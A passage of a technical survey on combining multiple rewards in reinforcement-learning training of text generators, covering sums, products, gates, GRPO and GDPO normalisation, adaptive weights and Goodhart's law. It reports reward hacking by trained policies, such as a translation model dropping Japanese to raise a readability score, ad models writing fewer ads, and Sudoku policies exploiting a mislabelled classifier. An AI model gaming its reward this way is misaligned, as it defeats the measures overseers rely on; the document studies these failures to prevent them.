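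The final system uses the same rewards but applies the penalties for overused phrases and risky words to the words responsible, instead of to the whole ad. Its predicted conversion was 0.203. In live traffic, it raised the real conversion rate by 9.19 per cent over an older production model, while a version trained only on example ads raised it by 5.25 per cent. Annotators compared 300 pairs of ads from these two newer systems without knowing which system had written which ad. They preferred the final system's ad in 49 per cent of pairs and the other in 9 per cent. The live test did not include the version with the highest predicted conversion, so we can't tell whether the trade-off reduced real sales.

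### Products

A product multiplies the scores, r = r1·r2·…·rn. The geometric mean takes the nth root of this, which changes the numbers but not the ranking. Multiplying one component by a weight doesn't change the ranking either, so a designer who wants that component to count for more has to raise it to a power. Doubling one score makes up for halving another. Story A would gain as much from raising its expressiveness from 0.1 to 0.2 as from doubling its relevance, so the reward strongly favors improving a story's weakest score.

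This incentive disappears when any score is exactly zero, because the whole reward is then zero regardless of the other scores. If every sampled text scores zero on at least one component, the policy learns nothing, as happens with BLEU's geometric mean on stories.

The ranking under a product also depends on where each scale starts. If we add 2 to every score in the example, A gets 3.0 × 2.1 = 6.3 and B gets 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so A and C now rank above B. The same change would not affect the ranking under a weighted sum. Negative scores are a worse problem, because two negative scores multiply to a positive reward.

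Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used a product to investigate what a learned reward model favours, a method they call reverse reward engineering. They trained policies on simple formulas and checked every 500 steps whether the score from StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model, rose along with the formula's own score. For open-ended questions they settled on

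r = (words / 100) · (distinct three-word runs / all three-word runs) · (similarity of answer and question),

where the similarity comes from a pretrained search model. On one of their two datasets, the rank correlation between the formula's score and the reward model's was −0.66 for length alone, 0.05 for length and repetition, and 0.86 for all three features.

Length is a poor goal for questions with one right answer, such as how many films a series has. For these, Kim and Seo replaced length and similarity to the question with similarity to a reference answer, and the correlation rose to 0.99. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types. When asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the policy trained without this distinction wrote a long list that included "honoring", while the policy trained with it answered "denigrating, disparaging, belittling".

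On the second dataset, distinguishing between question types lowered the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by GPT-4, from 41.5 to 37.2 per cent. But it preserved the policy's performance on other language tasks, where the ROUGE-L score stayed at its starting value of 34.9 instead of falling to 22.6.

The formula reproduces the reward model's general direction much better than its individual judgements. On a benchmark of answer pairs, the formula picked the better answer 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent for StarlingRM-34B. The whole comparison also treats StarlingRM-34B as the truth, although it is itself a proxy for human preferences.

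Kim and Seo also tried adding the features instead of multiplying them. The win rates were almost the same, 36.2 per cent for the sum and 37.2 for the product. But the sum led to longer answers, averaging 199 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 165, with more repetition and a lower ROUGE-L score on the other tasks, 31.4 instead of 34.9.

An invented example shows why a sum encourages padding. A 200-word answer with a length score of 2 and scores of 0.9 on both repetition and similarity gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 from the product and 2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8 from the sum. If the policy pads the answer to 400 words, so that its length score rises to 4, and the other two scores drop to 0.5, the product falls to 1.0 but the sum rises to 5.0.

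Products work better than sums in some settings and worse in others. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on several tasks. When a model with 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, it used the right format 88.2 per cent of the time after training on a product and 64.4 per cent after training on a sum. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on science questions and tested on GPQA, a very hard set. It used the right format in 77.5 per cent of answers after training on a sum, but in 38.0 per cent after training on a product, barely more than before training. On helpfulness and safety, the two rules gave nearly identical results.

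The GPQA result is probably due to the model getting only 28 per cent of the questions right. If a wrong answer scores zero, multiplying the scores gives no credit for its format, so the policy has little chance to learn the format on hard questions. The same product-trained model got 76 per cent right on an easier test and used the correct format there 98 per cent of the time.

### Gates

A gate pays out one component only if another reaches a threshold t:

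r = r1 if r2 ≥ t, and r = 0 otherwise.

With the gate in the opening table, no amount of relevance can make up for story A's expressiveness of 0.1. But above the threshold, more expressiveness doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't push the policy much beyond 0.4. The ranking also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, B fails as well, and C comes first with a relevance of 0.1. If every sampled text fails, the rewards provide no training signal, just as when every product is zero.

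Gates are therefore best suited to requirements that the policy already meets fairly often, such as a format. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*, combine a format gate with a weighted sum. Their policy receives a data table and a question, and has to return a short answer together with code that draws a chart. If the output does not have the required structure, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

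r = 0.50 · answer + 0.25 · code + 0.25 · chart.

A language model scores how well the answer matches the correct one. Half of the code score depends on whether the code runs, and half on whether it does what the question requires. A model that can read images scores the chart for readability and correctness. Rahman and colleagues chose the weights by trying a small grid of combinations.

They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. In the table, an output passes overall if its code runs, its answer is right and its chart gets at least 3.5 out of 5 for both readability and correctness.

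| Reward | Code runs | Answer right | Readability | Chart correctness | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91% | 31% | 3.84 | 3.86 | 22% |
| Without the gate | 87% | 25% | 3.38 | 3.25 | 17% |
| Without the answer score | 89% | 24% | 3.79 | 3.82 | 19% |
| Without code and chart scores | 82% | 28% | 2.98 | 3.10 | 13% |
| Before training | 77% | 27% | 2.81 | 2.69 | 13% |

Removing the gate lowered every measure. But the test has only 236 questions, so the five-point drop in the pass rate amounts to about twelve outputs. GPT-4o judged the answers and charts, and its scores correlated at 0.88 or higher with those of two human annotators.

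The overall test is stricter than the reward. An output with the right answer, no chart, and code that takes the right approach but crashes would fail the test, yet it receives a reward of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. A wrong answer also fails, but still receives 0.5 if the code and chart are perfect.

Rewarding only passing outputs would match the test exactly, but it would make learning harder for the policy. Before training, only 13 per cent of outputs passed. The system samples eight outputs per question, so if all questions were equally hard, about a third of the questions would have no passing output to reinforce. In practice the share would be higher, because passes would mostly come from the easier questions. The weighted sum gives partial credit, so the policy can still learn from outputs that fail.

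### Drawing one component for each prompt

Another approach is to pick one component k for each prompt, with probability pk, and score all the texts for that prompt on it alone. Texts are then compared on only one scale, so the designer doesn't have to make different scales comparable. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this to train an image generator on three rewards. It labelled each training prompt with one reward, and reports strong results on all three without tuning weights. With a fixed assignment like this, the policy could learn to be relevant on some prompts and expressive on others if each reward goes with a recognisable kind of prompt.

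Choosing one score at random for each prompt is equivalent, over many prompts, to a weighted sum with the probabilities as weights, so it does not help story B. On a prompt that scores relevance, the three stories average 0.53, and the advantages are +0.47 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.43 for C. On a prompt that scores expressiveness, the advantages of A and C are swapped. B loses probability both times. Averaged over the two prompts, the advantages are +0.02 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.02 for C, the same as under the equal-weight sum, but on each prompt the updates for A and C are more than twenty times as large and have opposite signs.

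Such swings may explain a result in *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which trained a speech generator on voice similarity, intelligibility and sound quality. With random draws, the scores oscillated early in training and then rose more slowly than with a weighted sum of components first put on a common scale. The paper tested this on one speech model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to text.

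The score can also be chosen to suit the task rather than at random. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model selects or writes a suitable scoring tool for each query. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also designed a fixed reward for each of four tasks. The one for translation was an equal mix of BLEU and a learned score. When they trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on these fixed rewards, its BLEU score on one translation test rose from 21.0 to 26.6, but its rating from a GPT-5 judge fell from 77.3 to 70.7. The model trained on all four tasks at once, so the translation reward may not be the cause. Still, making a learned score half of that reward did not prevent the judge's rating from falling while BLEU rose.

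### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that merging components into one reward always makes conflicting goals compete within the same update. Their alternative, PRISM, trains one version of the policy for each component, plus a negative version that learns to write texts that fail on at least one component. All versions share a single network. To choose each word, the system adds up the component versions' scores for the possible next words, weighting each one, and subtracts a share of the negative version's scores. Users can change the weights after training.

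This does not automatically favour balanced texts. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the ideal combined policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a KL penalty and a penalty for a low score on any component. Only the low-score penalty, which comes from the negative version, can put story B ahead of A and C when all three start equally probable. In the tool-calling test, removing the negative version lowered accuracy from 36.2 to 34.8 per cent.

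PRISM's lead over the other methods varied widely. On science questions, it scored 62.7 overall with one small model, compared with 45.0 for the best competing method. With a larger model, it scored 69.3 and a plain weighted sum scored 68.7. In the tool-calling test, PRISM used the right format 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for the plain sum. But a sum that first normalised each component separately reached 93.8 per cent and matched PRISM's accuracy, so the plain sum probably did worse on this test mostly because its components were on different scales.

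## Why the stated weights are not the effective weights

A component affects training only if its scores differ among the texts sampled for the same input. If every sampled story scores 0.9 for coherence, coherence adds the same amount to each reward and to the baseline, so it cancels out of the advantage. A component with a small weight and widely spread scores can therefore affect training more than one with a large weight and nearly constant scores. Several recent methods put the components on a common scale or change their weights during training. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from automatic measures, often on tasks with checkable answers.

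### Spread and effective weight

Suppose a reward adds relevance and coherence scores, each with weight 1, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Suppose also that among the stories sampled for one set of photos, the standard deviation is 0.20 for relevance and 0.02 for coherence. The variances of uncorrelated scores add, so the reward's variance is 0.20² + 0.02² = 0.0404. Relevance contributes 0.04 of that, or 99 per cent. Coherence will therefore rarely decide which of two stories gets the higher reward, even though it has the same weight as relevance in the formula.

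A component's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores among the sampled texts. Here, that is 0.20 for relevance and 0.02 for coherence. Coherence would need a stated weight of 10 to match relevance, and that figure would change as training changed the standard deviations. ReCo-RL's three stated weights were equal, but its effective weights are unknown because Hu and colleagues published averages, which don't show how much each score varied among the sentences sampled for a photo.

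Correlated components complicate this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly a component r_i correlates with the advantage A when the number of samples is very large:

corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + c_i) / (σ_i · σ).

Here σ_i is the component's standard deviation, σ is that of the total reward, and c_i is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. In the example, c_i is zero, and the correlations with the advantage are 0.995 for relevance and 0.10 for coherence. If the correlation between the two scores were −0.5 instead, coherence's correlation with the advantage would be −0.42. Training would then tend to favour the less coherent stories, even though coherence has a positive weight.

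### GRPO's group-relative advantage

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the recent work on this problem, gives text j in a group the advantage

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The three beach sentences with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.2, so their advantages are +1, 0 and −1. Scores of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28 would give the same advantages, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change them. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct an imbalance between components, because it divides the whole sum by one number, and relevance still supplies 99 per cent of the variance.

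Ichihara and colleagues showed the effect of such an imbalance when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added two rewards together: BLEURT, a learned metric, scored accuracy, and a formula called jReadability scored readability. In the training run they plotted, the readability scores always had the larger spread. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the starting model's.

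| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Each reward normalised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO-trained model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one translation, it wrote a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7 per cent before training.

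MO-GRPO, in the last row of the table, divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, then adds the results. Only 5.6 per cent of its outputs in the Chinese test were in another language. Ichihara and colleagues also tried adding a large penalty for text that was not Chinese. With this penalty, plain GRPO produced such text only 1.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the starting model's 71.5 per cent of the time, against 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. In the Japanese test, scaling the rewards by fixed values measured once before training also prevented the exploit, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group.

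Designers do not always want rewards to have equal influence. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, because opposing rewards of equal scale largely cancel out. They consider this the right outcome when both goals matter equally, but say that equal weighting can be a problem when one goal, such as safety, should take priority over another, such as style. They also acknowledge that they relied on automatic evaluators rather than human ones.

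The imbalance also appears outside translation. *Multi-GRPO*, by Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), normalises each reward separately for image generation to avoid it. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a language model trained on two signals from its own answers: a vote among them and a measure of its certainty. When the researchers added the raw scores before normalising, certainty had about ten times as much influence on each token's update as the vote, and accuracy suffered.

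### Different results with the same advantage

GRPO can also give a text that earns two rewards the same advantage as one that earns only one, even when both rewards use the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, demonstrates this with two yes/no rewards and two sampled texts. Each text's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

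| Totals of the two texts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Liu and colleagues argue that when a text is compared with one that fails both tests, it should get a larger update if it passes both than if it passes only one. GRPO gives the same update in both cases.

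Their remedy, GDPO, has three steps. It first normalises each reward k within the group:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k).

It then adds the results, with weights if the designer wants them:

A = w1·A1 + w2·A2 + … + wn·An.

Finally, it normalises A over the batch, which contains the texts for all the inputs in one update:

Â = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε),

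where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

In the table, totals of 0 and 2 mean that the texts differ on both rewards, so GDPO adds 0.71 twice. But GDPO can't distinguish every combination of rewards. Suppose two texts pass only test 1 and a third passes only test 2. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for test 1 and the opposite for test 2, so with equal weights they add up to zero for each text. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but that is true only of each reward separately.

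### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, based on the structure of the output, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, based on a comparison with the correct call. Their results are averages over five training runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
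| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained this way never learned the format, so GDPO's advantage on this task may not come from separating these cases. GDPO also removes the difference in scale between the two rewards, where correctness covers a range six times as wide as format.

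The mathematics test is cleaner because both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct final answer, and the other was for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
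| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though every model lost some accuracy in exchange for shorter responses. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10.

For code, the main reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. With that and a length reward, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but fewer of GDPO's programs failed with errors and fewer of its responses were too long. On one benchmark, 28.0 per cent of GDPO's programs failed with errors, compared with 30.0 per cent of GRPO's.

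### When an easy reward dominates

Even with normalisation, the models improved on the easier goal first. In the mathematics runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping correctness at 1. The share of overlong AIME responses moved by no more than 1.3 points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. A lower weight probably makes responses shorten more slowly but still reach the same length, since even a weak incentive is enough for a goal that is easy to meet.

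A gate that gave the length reward only if the answer was correct worked better. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both get 1. With the gate, the short wrong answer gets 0, the long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2, so giving up correctness for brevity lowers the reward. The table shows AIME accuracy and the share of overlong responses for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

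| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Only for short correct responses | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

With the gate, the GDPO-trained model was more accurate than before training and still rarely exceeded the limit. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.9 to 70.3 per cent and left GRPO's at 68.3. The weights also began to work as intended, with the number of overlong responses rising steadily as the length weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25.

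### Noise in a nearly constant score

A program that checks a tool call, a mathematical answer or a piece of code gives the same result each time. A language-model judge may score one story 0.90 and another 1.00 even though the second is no more coherent. GDPO divides such small differences by their standard deviation, which is also small, and this makes them as influential as real differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, which the invented scores below adapt to stories. Only story A is relevant to its photos, and the differences in coherence are noise.

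| Story | Relevance | Coherence | Sum | GDPO: relevance | GDPO: coherence | GDPO: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | +1.50 | −1.22 | +0.28 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | +1.22 | +0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The plain sum ranks A first by a wide margin. Normalising each reward separately puts B first, because it turns noise of 0.05 into an advantage of 1.22.

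Plain GRPO can also amplify noise when all the totals in a group are close. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO treats rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 much like rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. That is reasonable for pass/fail tests but discards information from graded scores. In a comparison on open-ended tasks, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. The same change reduced correct formatting to zero in the tool-calling test, so the best choice may depend on the rewards.

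Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, compares the two divisors mathematically. If the differences within a group are no larger than the measurement noise, dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives advantages of ordinary size, but chance determines their signs. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps those advantages small.

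Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, go further and give more weight to rewards with a larger spread. They multiply each separately normalised advantage by

w_k·σ_k / (w1·σ1 + … + wn·σn),

where σ_k is the reward's standard deviation in the group. But σ_k·A_k is just r_k minus its group mean, so the multiplication undoes the separate normalisation. DVAO ranks the texts exactly as the plain weighted sum does. It differs from GRPO only in its divisor, which is larger when the rewards disagree and so makes those updates smaller. Totals of 0 and 1 still get the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

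Even so, DVAO did much better than GDPO in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics tests, which again rewarded correct answers and short responses. The tests started from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

| Training | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
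| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

The GDPO-trained models kept at least 97.8 per cent of their responses within the length limit but answered fewer questions correctly than before training. Separate normalisation alone can't explain this drop, because a version that kept it but omitted GDPO's final batch step reached 38.8 and 45.4 per cent accuracy. These results conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the batch step made training more stable, possibly because of differences in the starting model or training settings.

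### Weights that respond to progress

Any fixed weight can become unsuitable as the spreads change. AW-GRPO, which Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, designed for text generation, lowers the weight of any reward that is rising quickly. It fits a curve to each reward's recent values to estimate the slope s_k, then updates the weight α_k in two steps:

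u_k = α_k · exp(−η·s_k), kept between a minimum and a maximum,

new α_k = u_k / (u1 + … + un),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If two rewards start at 0.5 each, with slopes of +0.2 and −0.1, and η is 1, their new weights are 0.43 and 0.57.

On English–Japanese translation, with the same two rewards as before, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.63 and raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86. AW-GRPO kept BLEURT at 0.66 and raised readability to 0.80. GPT-4o-mini preferred AW-GRPO's translations to GRPO's 74.5 per cent of the time. AW-GRPO's average weights were 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.31 for readability.

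Ichihara and Jinnai also trained a model to write advertisements, five for each request, with rewards for BLEU, BLEURT and variety. Under GRPO, the model learned to write fewer than five ads, which exploited the way the variety score was averaged. Adding penalties for breaking the format stopped this. With these penalties, 34 of AW-GRPO's 2,500 ads had the wrong length, compared with 50 of GRPO's, and AW-GRPO's ads were more varied. When the researchers also required certain keywords, the two methods performed almost equally.

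The slope measures how fast a score is rising, but not whether the text is getting better. The readability weight falls when a model quickly learns to write more readable Japanese, just as it does when the model exploits the formula. Ichihara and Jinnai evaluated their results with automatic scores and, for translation, GPT-4o-mini, so the evaluation does not show whether readers preferred the texts.

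### Weights based on relative spread

SAW, the method of He and colleagues, gives more weight to rewards whose scores still vary a lot relative to their average. For each reward it calculates the coefficient of variation over the batch,

CV_k = standard deviation of r_k / mean of r_k,

and sets the weight to that reward's share of the total:

ω_k = CV_k / (CV_1 + … + CV_n).

Suppose coherence averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and relevance averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.02 and 0.50, so SAW gives relevance 96 per cent of the weight. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the separately normalised rewards in GDPO. In GDPO, the weights reduce the influence of noise in a nearly constant score.

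For a yes/no reward that a share p of texts pass, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 when 10 per cent pass and 0.33 when 90 per cent pass, so SAW shifts weight towards the tests the policy still fails. But the coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every relevance score in the example would lower its coefficient from 0.50 to 0.08 without changing the differences between stories. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters most for learned reward models with no natural zero.

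SAW's gains on tool calling were small. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent under GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 under GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points. SAW added less than 3 per cent to the training time, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients reached similar accuracy but added around 160 to 190 per cent.

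He and colleagues also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Google's Gemini scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 under GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. Gemini supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, using the same instructions, so these gains show that SAW optimised Gemini's scores better. They don't show whether people would find the summaries better.

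### Assigning rewards to tokens

All these methods give every token in a text the same advantage, even if only a few tokens earned or lost a reward. If a database query is correct except for the name of one table, they penalize the entire query. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MRTPO, which directs each reward's advantage mainly to the tokens that reward depends on.

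For each reward, the method processes the finished text twice with the same policy. One prompt includes the information used to check every reward, such as the required format, an error message and the correct query. The other leaves out the information for reward k. At each position t, the method measures how far the policy's predictions for the next token differ between the two prompts. This gives a distance q from 0 to 1, and the token's weight for that reward is

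w_k,t = (1 − β) + β · q_k,t / (average q_k over the text).

With β = 0.5, the value used in the main tests, a token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5 and one with no distance gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the method redistributes the advantage across tokens without changing its total. For each token, the method multiplies each reward's GDPO advantage by that reward's weight, then adds the results.

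In writing database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6 per cent accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.3 for GDPO, and 73.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.6. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the larger model's accuracy to 71.0 per cent, so the gain depended on the right tokens receiving the credit. On instructions with 5 to 13 separate requirements, the share of prompts on which the model met all of them rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points on a benchmark of unfamiliar requirements. In tool calling, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but the smaller model learned the format much faster. After ten steps, it used the right format in 97 per cent of test cases, compared with 2 per cent under GDPO.

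Zhai and colleagues also tested SAW on database queries. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.3 to 65.9 per cent and raised the larger model's from 71.6 to 72.2. Adding it to MRTPO raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The method makes each training step 10 to 20 per cent longer and needs a reward whose checking information can be written as text. For stories, it might direct a repetition penalty to the repeated phrase, or a relevance reward to the words that name things in the photos. It would be harder to apply to a general score for narrative quality. Zhai and colleagues trained only with rewards that a program can check and used no human judges.

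### A test with human judges

*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did include human judgement. Its model takes an image that a user of Alibaba's Qwen App has just created or edited and suggests about six further edits, such as changing the colour of a hat. Its rewards covered predicted clicks, valid format, closeness to the starting model's language, length and variety. The system combined them in the same three steps as GDPO.

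The length and variety weights changed during training according to

new λ_k = λ_k + κ·δ_k, kept between 0 and a maximum,

where κ sets the speed of adjustment. The gap δ_k is positive while the policy misses its target for that quality and negative once it meets it, much as with weights learned as Lagrange multipliers. Zhang and colleagues capped the weights because too much pressure for variety could lead the model to suggest edits to unrelated, invented objects.

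Eight experts scored suggestions from 0 to 3 without knowing which system had written them. The table gives each system's total relative to that of an untrained model with a carefully written prompt. It also shows the share of suggestions that were redundant and the share that did not fit the image, such as suggestions to remove something that was not there.

| Training | Expert score | Redundant | Did not fit the image |
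|---|---|---|---|
| Example suggestions only | +332 | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| Rewards for clicks, format, language and length | +374 | 28.1% | 4.4% |
| Variety reward added | +383 | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| Separate normalisation and changing weights added | +405 | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for fitting the image added | +446 | 8.8% | 0.9% |

Normalisation and changing weights raised the expert score by 22. The experts judged 800 suggestions from each system, so if the score is a simple total, that is about 0.03 points per suggestion on a scale of 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues introduced both together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Redundancy fell more noticeably, from 19.1 to 11.9 per cent.

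Adding the reward for fitting the image raised the expert score by 41, nearly twice as much. None of the other five rewards directly checked whether an edit was possible on the image, so adjusting their weights could reduce impossible edits only indirectly.

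## Why higher proxy scores stop meaning better text

A reward can rise while the text gets no better, or gets worse, for three reasons. First, training favours texts that a score overrates as well as texts that are good. Second, it leads the policy to produce texts unlike any on which researchers checked the score. Third, when qualities compete, training improves those the reward includes at the expense of those it leaves out. Adding a score helps if it measures a quality the reward was missing, but another score for a quality already included helps less than it seems to, because automatic scores tend to have the same errors.

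All three are forms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin. In text generation, a score may match readers' judgements of ordinary texts but not their judgements of texts from a policy trained to raise that score. METEOR, for example, agreed best with ratings of human stories, yet training on it produced strings of common words.

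### Selection favours a score's errors

Suppose that a score equals a story's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Among stories with score x, the average true quality is then

average quality + (x − average score) · Vq / (Vq + Ve),

where Vq is the variance of quality and Ve the variance of the error. If quality averages 5, the error averages 0 and both variances are 1, stories that score 8 have an average quality of 6.5. Half of their apparent lead is error. If the error's variance is 3, their average quality is only 5.75.

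If a score's errors are independent of quality, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does, as Gao and colleagues point out. Such errors make the score too optimistic, but they can't explain why text gets worse as the score rises.

Errors in the reward do more damage when they correlate with a feature of the text, because a policy can learn to produce that feature every time. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a learned reward comes to overrate a feature. Annotators may have mislabelled texts that contain it. The feature may happen to be common in the good texts they labelled. Or the labelled data may contain few or no texts with the feature, so the reward for such texts is arbitrary.

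One experiment tested the effect of mislabelled training data using Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid and had to write the rest. Its reward came from a classifier that estimated the probability that the grid was valid. The classifier was trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were in fact invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

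The classifier was right about 99.3 per cent of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. Soon after training began, about 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15 per cent of the grids were valid. A model trained by maximum likelihood on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7 per cent right. The mislabelled grids were only 0.05 per cent of the data, so they barely affected the classifier's test accuracy, but the policy's output became concentrated on the grids that the classifier got wrong.

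The same thing happened in Chinese–English translation without any planted errors. A model learned to score each word from translations in which experts had marked the mistakes. Ellipses ("...") were free of marked errors 98.3 per cent of the time, so they earned high rewards. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run the policy overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had seldom marked as wrong. Instead of reporting that 66 countries had found evidence of Zika transmission, one translation said that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus".

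Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem with length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then score higher by padding its answers.

### Texts unlike those used to check the score

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy on texts similar to its training data. Training moves the policy away from such texts, so the reported accuracy may not hold for its later output. In another Sudoku test by Pang and colleagues, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The policy trained on this reward again scored above 0.8, though fewer than 10 per cent of its grids were valid.

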